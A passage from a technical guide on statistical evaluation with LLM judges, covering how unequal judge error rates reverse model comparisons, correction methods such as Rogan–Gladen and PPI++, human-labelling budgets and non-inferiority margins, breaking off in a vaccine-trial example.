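Fiedler's study of MMLU-Pro shows how much unequal error rates can distort a comparison. It compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which are about equally accurate on this benchmark. Fiedler removed the final answer letter from each response and asked the judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the true outcomes. Fiedler used a random third of the questions to estimate the judges' error rates and the rest to compare the models. There were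 1,290 usable questions in mathematics and 717 in biology.

In the table, a positive lead means that Gemma 3 is ahead. Leads are in percentage points, and brackets hold 95% intervals.

| Subject and judge | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen 2.5 | Difference in J | True lead | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
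| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) | +4.8 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) | +0.3 | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5, but both judges put it more than 11 points behind. In mathematics, the models were practically tied, but both judges reported a significant lead for Qwen 2.5.

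Fiedler also published the judges' sensitivity and specificity for each model, which show where the reversal comes from. In biology, Mistral Large passed 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 98.8% of Qwen 2.5's. Its specificity was 0.348 for Gemma 3 and 0.395 for Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3's true pass rate was 76.6%, so with Gemma 3 as system A the formula gives

Δ' = 0.382 × 4.8 + 0.766 × (74.6 − 98.8) − 0.234 × (34.8 − 39.5) = −15.6 points

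The same calculation for all four comparisons, in points, is as follows.

| Subject and judge | True lead after shrinking | Effect of sensitivity gap | Effect of specificity gap | Total | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +1.8 | −18.5 | +1.1 | −15.6 | −12.7 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +2.5 | −17.5 | +2.8 | −12.2 | −11.5 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.2 | −4.4 | +1.6 | −2.7 | −4.6 |
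| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.2 | −3.0 | −0.3 | −3.1 | −3.8 |

The totals differ somewhat from the measured leads because the error rates come from the calibration questions and the leads from the test questions. In every row, the sensitivity gap outweighs the true lead. With equal error rates, the biology lead would have shrunk to about 2 points but still favoured Gemma 3.

Gemma 4 31B also marked down the Gemma model, so family favouritism does not explain this result. Both judges passed 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, which suggests that the cause lies in the answers. Gemma 3 may have chosen the right letter after incomplete reasoning more often. The judges would then have failed the reasoning as instructed, and each such verdict would have counted as an error against the answer key.

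Fiedler repeated the comparison in law and engineering. Across the four subjects and two judges, the measured lead favored the wrong model in five of eight comparisons, and its interval excluded the true lead in six. The other two intervals included it only because large errors on the two models happened to cancel. In engineering, Gemma 4 31B's grades gave pass rates of 24% and 23% for models whose true rates were about 39% and 38%. In law, Mistral Large's grades gave 72% and 70% for models whose true rates were about 33% and 31%. Correcting the results with the calibration labels had mixed success.

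### The dispute over conservative errors

Long before LLM judges existed, epidemiologists disagreed about whether they could rely on equal error rates. Diamond and Lilienfeld objected in 1962 that equal error rates are unrealistic. Gullen and colleagues wrote in 1968 that investigators could take "some comfort" in knowing that misclassification makes a comparison conservative, even if they knew nothing about the size of the errors. Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification*, reported that the error rates of medical screening methods follow no simple model and violate the usual assumptions.

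Gullen and colleagues' algebra is correct, but it assumes that each error rate is the same in both groups. Investigators who know nothing about the errors would most need this result, but they can't rely on it because they don't know whether the rates are equal. Goldberg's finding that the bias comes mainly from false positives also fits the formula. Most people in a screening programme are healthy, so a difference in how often the test misclassifies healthy people biases the comparison most. When most answers pass, as in many evaluations of AI systems, the largest bias comes from a difference in how often the grader fails good answers.

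### Checks an evaluator can run

The most direct check is to estimate Se and Sp separately for each system, using a calibration set drawn from both, and to put a 95% interval on the difference in each rate as well as on the difference in J. If the calibration answers are independent, the standard error of the sensitivity gap is

SE(SeA − SeB) = √[SeA(1 − SeA)/mA + SeB(1 − SeB)/mB]

where mA and mB are the numbers of truly good answers from each system. The formula for specificity is the same, with the truly bad answers. If both systems answered the same items, a bootstrap that resamples whole items gives a more reliable interval.

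Comparing only J can hide a difference in sensitivity or specificity. When Mistral Large graded mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but its sensitivity was 6 points lower for Gemma 3 (interval 2.1 to 9.9). In engineering, the interval for the difference in J also included zero, but specificity was clearly lower for Gemma 3 (0.64) than for Qwen 2.5 (0.80). The measured lead in engineering was 9.3 points, but the true lead was 1.2 points.

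It is also useful to combine the gaps into one number, the false lead that they would produce:

false lead = pA × (SeA − SeB) − (1 − pA) × (SpA − SpB)

If the evaluator drew the answers at random, they can estimate pA from the calibration labels. The result is in points, so the evaluator can compare it directly with the measured lead.

Running a second judge on the same answers can reveal unequal errors without any labels. If two judges each have a positive J and the same error rates on both systems, they should favor the same system on average. If they clearly favor different systems, at least one judge errs unequally. On Fiedler's law questions, Mistral Large put Gemma 3 ahead by 2.5 points and Gemma 4 31B put it behind by 4.0, which was a useful warning even though neither lead was significant. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both judges were wrong in the same direction in biology.

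The evaluator should hide each system's identity from the grader by removing system names and any phrases in which a model introduces itself. This takes little effort and prevents favouritism based on names. A grader may still recognise a system by its style, however, and Pombal and colleagues found that a judge's preference for its own output was related to its ability to recognise that output. Hiding identity also doesn't reduce errors caused by item difficulty.

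A regression can examine several possible causes at once. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, models each score using a term for the grader, a term for the system and a term for each pairing of the two. The grader term measures general strictness. The pairing terms show whether a grader scores one system higher than the grader's strictness and the system's overall quality would predict. In the paper's simulated example, the pairing terms suggest that each of two LLM graders favours the system from its own family.

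With pass-or-fail verdicts, the pairing terms can be misleading if one of the graders is a trusted human. Equal errors shrink the odds ratio between the systems, from 1.26 to 1.19 in the running example, so a pairing effect appears even without favouritism. A regression on the true outcome avoids this:

log-odds of a "pass" verdict = a + b × truth + c × system + d × truth × system

Here truth is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and system is 1 for A and 0 for B. The coefficient c measures how differently the grader scores the two systems' bad answers, and c + d measures the same for their good answers. Both c and c + d are zero if the errors are non-differential.

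Adding item difficulty or answer length to the regression can help identify the cause. If c and c + d fall close to zero once difficulty is included, difficulty probably explains the unequal rates. Even then, the raw comparison is wrong, because the grader's overall rates still differ. Pombal and colleagues fitted a similar model to the HealthBench verdicts, accounting for each judge's leniency and each conversation's difficulty. They found more self-preference on criteria that penalise an answer, and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals. An evaluator can use such a pattern to identify which criteria to rewrite.

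### Why an interval that includes zero is not enough

If the interval for the difference in error rates includes zero, the labels are compatible with equal error rates, but also with the other values in the interval, some of which may be large enough to reverse the comparison. When Gemma 4 31B graded mathematics, the intervals for the differences in J, sensitivity and specificity all included zero. The sensitivity interval ran from 8.7 points lower for Gemma 3 to 0.5 points higher, and the judge's grades still showed a significant lead for one of two models that were practically tied.

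A small calibration set will usually produce such an interval. Suppose people label 100 answers from each system in the running example, and Se and Sp are both about 0.9. The interval for the false lead is then about ±8 points, twice the 4-point lead the evaluator expects to measure. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 1,700 labelled answers per system if the errors are independent.

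That is more labelling than the comparison would need without the grader, since trusted labels on both systems' answers to 463 items would be enough to detect A's lead with 80% power. An extensive check therefore makes sense mainly when the evaluator will reuse the grader on similar items with the same systems. For a single close comparison, having people grade the test may be cheaper.

The evaluator can conclude that the error rates are close enough if the interval for their difference contains only differences too small to matter. Dubois and colleagues recommend this approach for comparing graders and call the range of such differences a region of practical equivalence. They mention a common range of −0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale. That range would allow the grader's sensitivity to be 0.9 on one system and about 0.915 on the other, which would create a false lead of roughly 1 percentage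 point when 70% of answers are good.

A range in points is easier to justify, because the evaluator can base it on the size of the measured lead. If A's measured lead is 4 points and the interval for the false lead runs from −1 to +1, unequal grading errors can't account for the result, but they could account for the whole lead if the interval runs from −8 to +8.

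## Correcting the measured difference

If the grader's error rates are close enough on the two systems, an evaluator can undo the shrinking by dividing the measured difference by J:

corrected difference = Δ' / J

In the running example, dividing the measured 4-point difference by 0.8 recovers A's 5-point lead. The standard error grows by the same factor, from 1.43 to 1.78 points with 1,346 paired items, so the p-value and the power stay the same. The correction improves the estimate of the size of A's lead but adds no evidence that A is better.

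Gullen and colleagues thought that applying "the usual statistical techniques" to the corrected rates would give the planned power without a larger sample. With 463 items, the number needed with a perfect grader, the usual formula gives the corrected lead a standard error of 1.8 points. The true standard error is 3.0 points, because an evaluator who knows the grader's error rates still can't tell which verdicts are wrong. Using the smaller figure, the test would detect A's lead only 69% of the time, not the planned 80%. If the two systems were equally good, it would find a difference about 25% of the time instead of 5%. Using the right standard error brings the false alarm rate back to 5% but lowers the power to 38%, the same as without the correction.

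### Correcting one pass rate

The same reasoning can correct a single system's pass rate. Solving p' = J × p + (1 − Sp) for p gives

corrected pass rate = (p' + Sp − 1) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It gives (0.66 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.70 for system A and 0.65 for system B. If the grading error rates are the same for both systems, subtracting one corrected rate from the other cancels the specificity term and leaves Δ'/J.

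The formula can return impossible values, such as a pass rate below 0% or above 100%. Kim and colleagues used it to correct the share of review comments that GPT-5.4 had paired as similar. Among 94 pairs that trusted labels marked as dissimilar, GPT-5.4 called 3 similar, an error rate of about 3.2%. A measured share below 3.2% therefore gives a negative corrected share, which the researchers replaced with zero. An evaluator who gets an impossible pass rate should look into the cause before replacing it. Chance may explain a value slightly outside the possible range, but one far outside it suggests that the error rates do not apply to the test.

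### When the error rates are estimates

In practice, J comes from a calibration set and has its own uncertainty. Fiedler derives the variance of the corrected difference when both systems share one estimate of J. In the notation used here, it is

SE² = V' / (nJ²) + [Δ × SE(J) / J]²

The first term is the uncertainty from the test items and the second is the uncertainty from the calibration labels. With 100 true passes and 100 true fails in the calibration set, SE(J) is 0.042, so the calibration labels contribute 5 × 0.042 / 0.8, or about 0.27 points. The test items contribute 1.78 points. The squares of the two terms add, so the total standard error is 1.80 points and the 95% interval for A's lead is 5 ± 3.5 points.

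A calibration set of only 200 answers adds little error to the corrected lead, because an error in J changes a 5-point lead by only a few percent, or a fraction of a point. An error in J cannot turn a lead into a deficit unless the estimate is so poor that the sign of J is in doubt.

Suppose the evaluator estimates error rates separately for each system instead of assuming they are equal, again using 100 true passes and 100 true fails per system. The corrected pass rates then have separate errors, and the standard error of the difference rises from 1.8 to 4.4 points. This follows from Lee and colleagues' variance formula for one corrected pass rate, adjusted for paired test items.

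Each estimate of sensitivity or specificity has a standard error of 3 points. The table shows how much an error of that size changes the corrected lead.

| Rate that is off by 3 points | Calculation | Shift in the corrected lead |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on A's answers | 0.70 × 3 / 0.8 | 2.6 points |
| Specificity on A's answers | 0.30 × 3 / 0.8 | 1.1 points |
| Sensitivity on B's answers | 0.65 × 3 / 0.8 | 2.4 points |
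| Specificity on B's answers | 0.35 × 3 / 0.8 | 1.3 points |

The square root of the sum of their squares is 4.0 points, so the standard error would still be 4.0 points with unlimited test items. An error in a shared estimate moves both systems' corrected rates together and largely cancels in the difference. An error in a separate estimate moves only one system's corrected rate, and its effect depends on that system's pass rate of 65% or 70% rather than on the 5-point lead. With a standard error of 4.4 points, the comparison has about a 21% chance of detecting A's lead.

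*Noisy but Valid* describes a similar problem for a single system. It tests whether a system's failure rate is below a limit, using a threshold that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Suppose the limit is 25%, people have labelled 100 answers and found 25 failures, and the judge has graded another 10,000. If the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers, about 98% of the variance in the paper's formula comes from the 100 labels, so grading more answers with the judge would hardly reduce it.

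If the evaluator assumes that error rates are the same for both systems when they differ, dividing by J also enlarges any false lead the unequal errors have created. With a J of 0.8, the 2.8-point false lead described earlier between two equally good systems would become 3.5 points. The evaluator must therefore choose between a precise estimate that may be biased and a less biased one that may be too imprecise to use.

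### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach, prediction-powered inference (PPI), combines a few trusted labels with many machine predictions and avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it as a general method in 2023. According to *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025), other researchers had proposed an essentially equivalent method in 2018 for automatic measures of text quality, where it improved data efficiency by only about 10%.

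For a paired comparison, each item has two differences. The grader's difference is its verdict on A's answer minus its verdict on B's, which is 1, 0 or −1, and the human difference is the same calculation with human labels. Suppose people label both answers to 200 items drawn at random from the 1,346 in the running example. PPI then works as follows:

1. Average the grader's difference over all 1,346 items. Say that A leads by 4.0 points.
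2. Average the human difference over the 200 labelled items. If people pass only A on 21 items and only B on 10, A leads by 5.5 points.
3. Average the grader's difference over the same 200 items. If the grader passes only A on 32 and only B on 23, A leads by 4.5 points.
4. Subtract the grader's lead on the labelled items from the human lead. The average human correction is 5.5 − 4.5 = 1.0 point.
5. Add the correction to the grader's lead on all items: 4.0 + 1.0 = 5.0 points.

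The corrected difference is right on average, whatever errors the grader makes, as long as the labels are correct and the labelled items are a random sample of the test. If the grader favours B, the bias raises B's measured lead on both the full test and the labelled items, so the subtraction removes it.

However, PPI in this form can be less precise than ignoring the grader. In the running example, the correction varies more from item to item than the human difference does, because it includes the grader's random errors. A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader's verdicts a weight, λ:

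estimate = human lead on labelled items + λ × (grader's lead on all items − grader's lead on labelled items)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the estimate from the human labels alone. The estimate is most precise when λ equals the covariance of the human and grader differences divided by the variance of the grader differences. In the running example, λ is then 0.43, and the estimate is 5.5 + 0.43 × (4.0 − 4.5), or about 5.3 points.

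The next table compares the methods in the running example. Every method uses 400 human labels, and all but the first also use the grader's verdicts on 1,346 items.

| Method | Main assumption | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only, 200 items | Labelled items are a random sample of the test | 2.7 points |
| Division by a shared J | Error rates are the same on both systems | 1.8 points |
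| Rogan–Gladen with separate rates | Each system's error rates are the same in calibration and test | 4.4 points |
| PPI | Labelled items are a random sample of the test | 3.0 points |
| PPI++ | Labelled items are a random sample of the test | 2.3 points |

Rogan–Gladen with separate rates does worse than the human labels alone because it uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates, not to compare the systems' pass rates directly. PPI++ uses the labels for both purposes.

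*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves how estimators of a single pass rate rank in precision. With large samples and the best weight, PPI++ is as precise as any standard estimator can be without further assumptions. Ordinary PPI is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is less precise still. In simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The low standard error for division by a shared J is consistent with this ranking because it depends on an extra assumption that the proof does not make.

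### When the calibration set differs from the test

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because evaluators often reuse an old calibration set whose pass rate differs from that of the current test. In that case, Rogan–Gladen remains valid if the grader's sensitivity and specificity have not changed, while PPI can become biased.

In their simulation, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the system truly passed 50% of the test items. This judge reports 60% on average. If the system passed 75% of the calibration items, which is the judge's crossover, the judge would also report 75% there. PPI would therefore make no correction and leave the estimate at 60%. Rogan–Gladen would give (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), which is the correct 50%.

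The estimated difference between two systems has the same weakness. Suppose A led B by 15 points on an older set of items. The running example's grader would have measured 12 points there, so PPI would add 3 points to the current measured lead instead of 1, and estimate the true lead at 7 points instead of 5.

This advantage is limited, however. Pass rates usually shift because the items have become harder or cover new subjects, and such changes can also alter the grader's error rates, as Fiedler's results for mathematics and biology showed. An evaluator who can label a random sample of the current test avoids this problem. Rogan–Gladen is therefore mainly useful when new labels are unavailable and the evaluator has good reason to believe that the old error rates still hold.

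PPI++ still depends on this assumption when the labels come from another system. Fiedler shows that using B's labelled answers to estimate A's pass rate without bias requires λ = 1/J, and the formula is then identical to Rogan–Gladen.

### Results on real comparisons

Fiedler tried these estimators on the comparisons of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B in which the judges' raw verdicts often favoured the wrong model. Shared Rogan–Gladen estimated each judge's error rates from labels on Qwen 2.5's answers to a third of the questions and applied those rates to both models. PPI++ used the same number of labels, split between the two models. Rogan–Gladen with separate rates used twice as many labels. Leads are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets, and a positive lead favours Gemma 3.

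| Subject and judge | True | Raw | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, separate | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
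| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| Law, Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to 37.4) | −13.0 (−45.7 to 24.5) | +1.1 (−7.7 to 10.3) |
| Law, Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 (−17.7 to 1.1) | −5.6 (−24.5 to 12.9) | +1.0 (−7.6 to 9.6) |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (12.2 to 31.9) | −7.3 (−29.1 to 12.2) | +4.4 (−4.9 to 13.3) |
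| Engineering, Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 (−4.6 to 10.8) | +2.3 (−11.8 to 17.4) | +5.5 (−3.9 to 14.8) |

Shared Rogan–Gladen made every raw lead larger, including those that pointed in the wrong direction. In biology, Mistral Large's raw figure was −12.7 points, and its J on Qwen 2.5's answers was 0.38. Dividing the raw figure by J gave −33 points for a model that was actually ahead by 4.8. The intervals missed the true lead in six of the eight comparisons.

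With separate error rates, all eight intervals contained the true lead, but they were between 16 and 116 points wide. PPI++ did best overall. Its intervals contained the true lead in seven of the eight comparisons and were at most about 19 points wide.

Its biology estimates were still about 9 points too high, most likely because of an unlucky split of the questions. When J is low, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, and Gemma 3 probably had a larger lead on the labelled third of the questions than on the rest. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the PPI++ intervals by about 40%, but in biology neither of the narrower intervals contained the true lead.

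Fiedler also simulated a comparison with a true lead of 5 points and a J of 0.3 on one model's answers. When J was 0.6 on the other model's answers, the shared Rogan–Gladen estimate was further from the true lead on average than the estimate from raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true lead less often. The coverage of PPI++ intervals stayed close to the intended level throughout.

Correction can also make a good ranking worse. Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction by ranking six models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, on 100 random splits of the data. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw verdicts never produced the exact human ranking, while the corrected verdicts produced it in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw verdicts produced it in 86% of splits and the corrected verdicts in only 46%. GPT-4.1's bias was too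 small to change the order, so the correction mostly added noise from a small calibration set. When the calibration set grew from 10% to 40% of the data, correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising its success rate from 61% to 75%.

Judge scores may need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". This may be because such a judge adds little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one system can produce a significant difference. Arawjo advises researchers never to run significance tests on raw judge scores. This is stricter than the theory requires, since pass-or-fail grading errors do not raise the false positive rate when error rates are the same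 for both systems, but it is sensible for anyone who has not shown that they are the same.

### When human labels alone do better

An evaluator who pays people to label answers could use those labels directly and ignore the grader. How much the grader adds depends on ρ, the correlation between its results and the human ones. Even with unlimited free verdicts, PPI++ makes each human label worth at most

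1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that for a single system's pass rate, no unbiased method can exceed this limit without using extra information about the items.

In the running example, ρ² for the paired differences is 0.34, so each human label used with the grader is worth at most 1.5 human labels used alone. With equal, independent errors, ρ² equals J²V/V', the reciprocal of the factor by which grading errors multiply the number of items needed (1 / 2.91 = 0.34). A grader that nearly triples the number of items needed therefore saves at most about a third of the human labels.

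The same grader looks much better on individual answers. For system A's pass rate alone, ρ² is 0.60, and each label is worth up to 2.5 labels used without the grader. Part of that correlation comes from easy items that both systems pass and hard items that both fail, and pairing already removes this variation. An evaluator planning a paired comparison should calculate ρ² from the item-by-item differences, because ρ² for single answers overstates how much the grader will help.

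Dorner and colleagues also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the system passes. The judge can then at most double the value of the human labels. For example, suppose a system fails 10% of items and a judge misgrades 10% of its good answers and 10% of its bad ones. The judge's J is 0.8, but it makes errors as often as the system fails. ρ² is 0.39, and each human label is worth at most 1.6 labels used without the judge.

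They tested the limit on MMLU and MT-Bench. The gain was often well below two, and it exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped, but with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain stayed below two for models that were stronger than the judge or only slightly weaker. The limit is therefore a serious problem for anyone using an older model to judge a new one.

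A judge can do better if judging is easier than answering, as it may be when the judge has a reliable answer key. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four.

Lee and colleagues ask when Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone, given the same number of labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J must be above about 0.71, and the pass rate must not be too close to 0% or 100%. With a J of 0.8, the pass rate must lie between 17% and 83%. With many labels, their condition is equivalent to ρ² > 0.5. Dorner and colleagues' result implies that a judge no more accurate than the system it grades cannot meet this condition. In the running example, the grader meets it for each system's pass rate but not for the paired difference, which is why Rogan–Gladen with separate rates did so poorly there.

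None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier task for the judges. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human choices on another set of Arena data. If its errors were equally common in both directions and each side won half the votes, adding its predictions would make each human label worth at most 1.16 labels. Newer judges may do better, but disagreement among people limits how well any judge can predict one person's vote.

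Another result from Arena data suggests that weak judges add very little to human votes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using human votes on 10% of the prompts (41 to 49 votes per comparison). The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. By the standard formula, the human votes alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide.

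### How many answers people need to label

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the problem as a two-stage design. An LLM judge grades every item, and people then label a random subset. If a study would need n* items with human labels alone, the combined design matches its precision when

1 / n* = (1 − ρ²) / m + ρ² / n

where m is the number of items that people label and n is the number that the judge grades. For example, if n* is 200, ρ² is 0.7 and the judge grades 2,000 items, people need to label only 65.

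Having the judge grade more items reduces the human work only up to a point, because the number of human reviews, m, can never fall below n* × (1 − ρ²). When n* is 100, doubling the judge's items from 200 to 400 saves 3 of 95 human reviews if ρ² is 0.1, and 8 of 33 if ρ² is 0.8.

Detecting A's 5-point lead takes 463 items with human labels alone. With a ρ² of 0.34 and 2,000 items graded by the judge, people would need to label both systems' answers to about 330 items. This reduces the labelling by about 29% and doesn't require equal error rates. Even with unlimited judge-graded items, people would have to label about 304.

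The plan depends on an accurate estimate of ρ². If the estimate from a pilot study were 0.5 but the true value were 0.34, people would label only about 262 items, and the power would be about 71% instead of 80%.

When the judge is more reliable on some kinds of item than on others, people should label a larger share of the items it handles badly. The estimate must then weight each labelled item by the inverse of its chance of selection. In Kim's example, there are 500 items of each of two kinds, and ρ² is 0.8 for one kind and 0.3 for the other. To match the precision of 200 items graded only by humans, the most efficient plan labels 33 items of the first kind and 61 of the second, a total of 94. Sampling both kinds at the same rate would take about 101. The largest saving in Kim's calculations was 12.9%, so unequal sampling is worthwhile mainly when labels are expensive and the judge's reliability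 varies a great deal.

### Choosing and reporting an estimator

PPI++ is the best default for a single comparison when people can label a random sample of the test. Dividing by a shared J is more precise, but confirming that the error rates are equal often takes more labels than the comparison itself, so it suits a grader that the evaluator has already checked extensively on the same systems and similar items. An evaluator can proceed as follows:

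1. Draw about 100 items at random from the test and have people label both systems' answers without seeing the grader's verdicts.
2. Calculate ρ² between the human and grader differences. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. The running example's grader, at 0.34, falls in between, so the choice depends on the price of a label. A sample of 100 items gives only a rough value, and the plan should allow for a lower one.
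3. If the grader is worth using, find the number of labelled items from Kim's formula and draw the additional items at random. Otherwise, spend the budget on human labels and leave the grader out.
4. Choose the estimator before seeing the corrected results. Use PPI++ unless there is already strong evidence of equal error rates, in which case divide by J. Use Rogan–Gladen with separate rates only if the labelled answers cannot come from the current test and their error rates should still apply.
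5. Calculate a 95% interval that includes the uncertainty from both the test items and the labels. With several hundred items, a bootstrap can do this by resampling labelled and unlabelled items separately and keeping the two systems' answers to each item together. Arawjo found bootstrap intervals unreliable with fewer than 100 items, and evalstats, the software that accompanies the paper, uses other methods for small samples. It reports no statistics with fewer than 15 items or 15 human labels.
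6. Report the raw and corrected differences, the estimator, the interval, the number of items and labels, and how the labelled items were chosen. Fiedler also recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with intervals, and the difference in J between the systems. If J is low or differs greatly between the systems, Fiedler's advice is to weaken the claim instead of looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable answer.

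In the PPI++ worked example, the main result could read: "A led B by 4.0 points on the grader's verdicts and by 5.3 points after correction with PPI++ (95% interval 0.8 to 9.8). The test had 1,346 items, and people labelled a random 200 of them."

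## Judging a claim that two systems do not differ

Developers often claim that two systems perform equally well, for example that a cheap model matches an expensive one or that a new version is as safe as the last. Grading errors shrink a real gap between systems on average, and a poor enough grader hides it. This makes an improvement harder to show, but it can make it easier to claim that neither system is better. Developers therefore have a reason to look for a better grader when they want to show an improvement, but not when they want to show that nothing got worse.

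### Non-significant results and non-inferiority tests

The claim that two systems do not differ is weakest when it rests on a non-significant result. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) explains that such a result does not show that two treatments are equal, because the study may have been too imprecise to detect the difference.

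In the running example, about 62% of tests with 463 shared items would miss A's 5-point lead. Suppose one of these tests measures a 3-point lead for A, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 7.8. Dividing by J to correct for grading errors gives an interval from −2.2 to 9.7 points. The two systems may be equally good, but A may also be almost 10 points better.

A non-inferiority test checks whether a new system is worse than the old one by less than a stated margin. The evaluator chooses the margin in advance, as the largest loss acceptable in return for, say, a lower price. The new system passes only if the 95% interval for its deficit lies entirely below the margin. A small test usually gives a wide interval that extends past the margin, so imprecision makes the claim harder to support. An equivalence test requires the whole interval for the difference to lie within the margin in both directions.

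The margin needs a justification. Axelsson argues that researchers who treat a difference as noteworthy when it favours a new treatment can't call the same difference unimportant in a non-inferiority trial. By that standard, a developer who advertises 2-point gains should not use a 5-point margin for losses.

### Adjusting the margin

When the grader errs equally on both systems, the margin has to shrink by the same factor as the difference:

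margin for the grader's verdicts = J × true margin

With J = 0.8, a 5-point margin on the true difference becomes a 4-point margin on the measured difference. Suppose a developer will replace A with the cheaper B if B is less than 5 points worse. B is actually 5 points worse, so it should fail, and a valid test would pass it only 2.5% of the time. The developer runs 5,000 shared items and measures a deficit of 3.5 points, with an interval that ends at 4.95. B therefore passes if the developer uses the 5-point margin, but fails with the correct 4-point margin. Dividing the measurements by J also leads to a fail, because the corrected deficit is 4.4 points and its interval ends at 6.2, above the original 5-point margin.

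| Shared items | Chance that B passes, 5-point margin | Chance that B passes, 4-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,346 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | 27% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 48% | 2.5% |
| 40,000 | 97% | 2.5% |

Running more items makes the unadjusted test worse, because the measured deficit converges to 4 points, which is below the 5-point margin. With enough items, the test passes any system that is less than 6.25 points worse. If J were 0.3, the test would pass systems up to almost 17 points worse.

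The loss can grow over repeated comparisons. Axelsson warns that if treatment B is non-inferior to A and C is non-inferior to B, C may still be worse than A by more than the margin. With the unadjusted 5-point margin and J = 0.8, a developer who compares each new version only with the previous one could lose nearly 19 points over three releases without failing a test.

The correct margin is harder to meet. If two systems are equally good and truly differ on 15% of items, the test needs about 1,350 items to give the new system an 80% chance of passing with this grader, compared with about 470 with a perfect grader. To account for J being an estimate, one can compare the original 5-point margin with the corrected interval, which includes the uncertainty in J. Neither approach protects against error rates that differ between the systems, which can create or hide a deficit.

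### The tuberculosis-vaccine simulation

Medical researchers face a severe form of this problem when they compare new tuberculosis vaccines for infants with BCG, the only vaccine available. Tuberculosis disease is uncommon and slow to develop, so some trials instead count infections, using an imperfect blood test. Grint, White and colleagues (2026), in *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes*, simulated such trials to see how often a vaccine worse than BCG would pass.

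A new vaccine would pass if the interval for the risk ratio (its infection risk divided by the risk with BCG) lay entirely below the margin of 1.25. The researchers set the true ratio equal to that margin. They simulated 2,000 trials for each combination of test accuracy and infection risk, with 7,200 to 32,000 participants per trial. With a perfect blood test, the vaccine should have passed in about 2.5% of the trials.

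In the next table, sensitivity is the share of infected children who test positive, and specificity is the share of uninfected children who test negative. The last three columns show how often the worse vaccine passed at different two-year infection risks with BCG.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | 2% risk | 5% risk | 8% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
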